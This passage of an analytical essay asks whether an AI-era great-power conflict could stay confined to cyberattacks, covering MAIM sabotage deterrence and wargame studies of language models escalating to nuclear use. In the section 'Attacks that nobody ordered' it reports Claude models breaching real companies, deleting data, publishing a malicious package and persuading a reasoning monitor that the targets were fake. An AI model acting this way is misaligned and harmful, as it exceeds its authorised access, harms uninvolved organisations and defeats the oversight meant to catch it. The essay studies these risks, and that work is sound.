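Nuclear weapons push the other way by raising *C*. Suppose that a conventional war would add a cost of 50, a nuclear war would cost 5,000, and any use of force carries a 10% risk of nuclear war. Then

*C* = 50 + 0.10 × 5,000 = 550.

B would now hold back over the region, because 300 is less than 550, but would still fight for its independence, because 1,500 is more than 550. Nuclear deterrence works badly on a state that thinks defeat would be as bad as nuclear war. A Lowy Institute article claims that states racing to build advanced AI would think this way, and would accept a high probability of catastrophe to avoid certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty. That is an extreme case, because most defeated countries still have a great deal left to lose.

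Cyberattacks would also wear down B's ability to use force. Suppose force would raise B's chance of keeping the region by 40 percentage points on the first day, and this gain falls by 10 points a day as B's military networks fail. With *C* back at 100, force is worthwhile only for the first three days, so B has to decide quickly. A might think it should hit B's military networks as hard as possible at the start. If the attack worked completely, it would keep the war contained by leaving B unable to fight, but if it only partly worked, B would have some missiles left and a strong reason to fire them at once.

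Real leaders would not know any of these numbers, and B might use force because it wrongly believed it was about to lose everything. A could reduce the danger by demanding little, but B would have to believe A would stop there. Delaney doubts that the United States could convincingly promise China, before gaining overwhelming power, that it would not abuse that power, because the usual international pressures would no longer bind the United States once it had it.

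### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from the same fear of total defeat. It predicts that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain lasting dominance. The paper proposes that states turn this prospect into a stable form of deterrence, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state would spy on its rival's project to track its progress. If the project became too threatening, the state would covertly interfere with its training runs, and in the end could physically attack the data centres.

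Delaney sets out a more detailed ladder of attacks, partly drawn from the paper, and thinks they become much less likely towards the top:

1. Cyberattacks on data centres and on the training of AI models
2. Secret physical sabotage, for example by hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables
3. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centres and the electricity grid
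5. Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
6. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the continental United States

Only the first of these stays inside networks, so a conflict under MAIM would not necessarily be cyber-only. Its supporters hope a rival will back down after the milder attacks because it can see that harsher ones might follow.

Delaney gives rough odds, with the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur. There is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone. If China did expect that, there is a 60% chance that it would attack and delay the American project by at least six months. There is then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The same figures imply a chance of

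0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 17%

that China would attack and the United States would not back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war. These are one researcher's guesses, and the attacks might never go beyond hacking.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop a determined rival, because a state loses its AI programme whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the rival down by forcing it to spend heavily on protection. They add that a rival that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions, and other states could then consider "sober next steps". This is a reasonable answer about the speed of the race, but it does not offer reassurance that the conflict would stay out of the physical world, since the next steps in escalation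 are physical.

Rivals may also be unable to tell when someone has crossed a red line. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that they can't see each other's progress well enough. MAIM's main red line is AI that does AI research with no human help, and David Abecassis thinks such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM.

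Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have suggested a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival seems keen to find out how destructive it would have to be. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, rivals have held back from crippling American infrastructure partly because they fear physical retaliation. A cyber-only war would consist of such attacks, so it would risk provoking that retaliation.

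Physical attacks on data centres are also more than a theoretical last step in escalation. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that in 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, called for an international moratorium on advanced AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Delaney, a fellow critic, question whether either side could win a decisive lead, since Chinese AI is probably only months behind American AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a short lead into a very long one. The critics' view offers more hope for containment, because a country that expects to catch up within months has much less reason to start a war.

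Strong cyber defences around AI projects could make a physical conflict more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can sabotage a project without bombing it, and should build data centres in remote places. But security weak enough to let China sabotage a project would also make theft easier.

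Researchers at RAND have proposed relying on resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint. In the illustration, resilience lowers *L*, because a state that can survive a cyberattack has less reason to respond with missiles. Resilience seems a sounder basis for containment than leaving networks open to attack. But it has to work for both sides, and a more resilient American AI industry would not reassure a rival that feared American dominance.

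### Whether the firebreak would bind AI systems

Human reluctance keeps hacking from escalating to bombing, and an AI system might not share that reluctance. If it compared attacks only by their effects, it would see no difference between shutting down a server with a missile and shutting it down by hacking.

An AI might still hold back from physical attacks for other reasons. Language models learn from the writing of people, who treat bombing as a much bigger step than hacking, and the models may do the same. Developers could also train a model never to use physical force without a person's approval, and it might follow that rule more reliably than an angry leader keeps to a habit of restraint.

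Few experiments have offered AI systems a choice between hacking and physical force. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, including trade deals, cyberattacks, invasions and nuclear strikes. Some simulations began after one country had hacked another, some after an invasion, and some with no incident. The table shows the share of all actions that were violent but not nuclear.

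| Model | No incident | After a cyberattack | After an invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.96% | 0.55% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.58% | 4.69% | 4.81% |

If the models had a firebreak, they should have been less violent after a cyberattack than after an invasion. Three of the four were, but the differences are small compared with the margins of error, and GPT-3.5 was more violent after the cyberattack. The models weren't reliably more violent after a cyberattack than after no incident. The survey experiments tried to separate the type of attack from the harm it did, but the simulation couldn't, because a cyberattack and an invasion do different amounts of harm.

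In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave language models and 214 human experts the same crisis scenario between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose cyber operations more often than GPT-3.5 did, and GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. This is a difference between models, so it doesn't show that any of them chose cyber operations in order to avoid force.

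Lamparth and colleagues also ran the game with and without the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when given these priorities, perhaps because it put protecting the fleet first. A general instruction to avoid escalation is evidently a poor substitute for a firebreak between cyber and physical attacks.

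All these models date from 2023 or 2024. Two studies from 2026 tested newer ones, but neither offered hacking as an option, so they are evidence only about how AI systems behave near other thresholds. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. As a deadline approached, models facing defeat often escalated sharply. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing.

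This is what the escalation condition predicts for a losing side that is running out of time. But the deadline may not have been the only cause. In the game, the side that escalated further gained territory, and in some of the deadline scenarios the models were also told that losing meant the destruction of their government.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models one-off multiple-choice questions about crises and found much more restraint than Payne did. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers about escalation, though some threatened to use them in a fifth or more. The models were under much less pressure than in Payne's games because they had no live opponent or history of losing.

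They were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and the five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and something milder on others. A firebreak that usually holds isn't much protection in a long war. If an AI made 100 separate decisions, each with a 1% chance of choosing physical force, the chance that it would do so at least once would be

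1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Human approvers could catch most of these choices if they had time to check them. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Those commitments don't cover cyberattacks or conventional missiles.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

An AI system could also spread a war to targets that neither side meant to attack. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

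During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with a similar name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 went further, publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public site most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key from one of them to get into a real security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the incident with clearer evidence, the model wrote more often that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

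Anthropic says the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were reckless in pursuing their task. Both faults would be dangerous in a war. If an army ordered an AI to disable an enemy's fuel depots, the AI might attack a company with a similar name in a neutral country, or enter a network that also carries warnings of nuclear attack, and explain away every sign of its mistake. The victim would think the attack was deliberate and might respond with missiles.

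Such mistakes seem to be rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. But a cyber war could involve a huge number of runs, and in each the AI would be trying to break into real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate British test, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

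In all four of Anthropic's incidents, a single model was working on its assigned task. The company found no attempt to hide evidence or coordinate with other AI systems, so the incidents don't suggest that the models were pursuing aims of their own. Newer models also took severely harmful actions much less often in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. An army would still be taking a large risk by using a system that did this so often in difficult cases.

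Proper isolation would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but an army can't isolate an AI that it sends to attack an enemy. The army could instead use a second AI to monitor the first. Anthropic's live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably in tests. Another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the targets weren't real.

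### Harm without missiles

A war that stayed inside computer networks could still kill many people. The attacks in this scenario would shut down power grids for weeks, and other services would fail too. Water pumps need electricity, and hospitals have generators, but these need fuel, and fuel suppliers need working pumps, phones and payment systems. People who could not use their bank accounts would struggle to buy food and medicine even if the shops were open.

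Here is another illustration with invented numbers. In a country of 50 million people where 1% of the population dies in a normal year, about 1,370 people die each day. If a month of failing services raised the death rate by 10%, about 4,100 more people would die:

1,370 × 0.10 × 30 ≈ 4,100.

Most of the people who died because of the blackout would probably be old or already ill, and many would not appear in any count of the war's dead. The real number of deaths could be much lower if engineers restored power quickly, or much higher if the blackout came in a cold winter.

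When attackers disrupted the hospital in Greiz and the French blood banks, other hospitals and cold stores could take over. If every hospital in a region lost its systems at once, ambulances would have no other hospital nearby to take patients to.

RAND considers futures in which disruption caused by AI spreads through infrastructure and supply chains, and suggests that the ability to recover could decide whether some nations survive. Rich countries with spare equipment and trained engineers would have a better chance than poor ones. Poor countries that took no part in the war could still be harmed if they used the same cloud services and payment systems as the countries fighting it.

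A contained war isn't always less harmful. A missile strike on a remote data centre might kill a few people, while a cyberattack that causes a month-long blackout could kill thousands. The missile strike might still be the worse choice, because it could start a much larger war. But a leader who thinks only about avoiding that war may choose a cyberattack that does far more harm to civilians.

The harm would also make it harder to keep the war in cyberspace. The survey experiments suggest that deaths would make the public want stronger retaliation. The victim's government could claim a legal right to respond with missiles.
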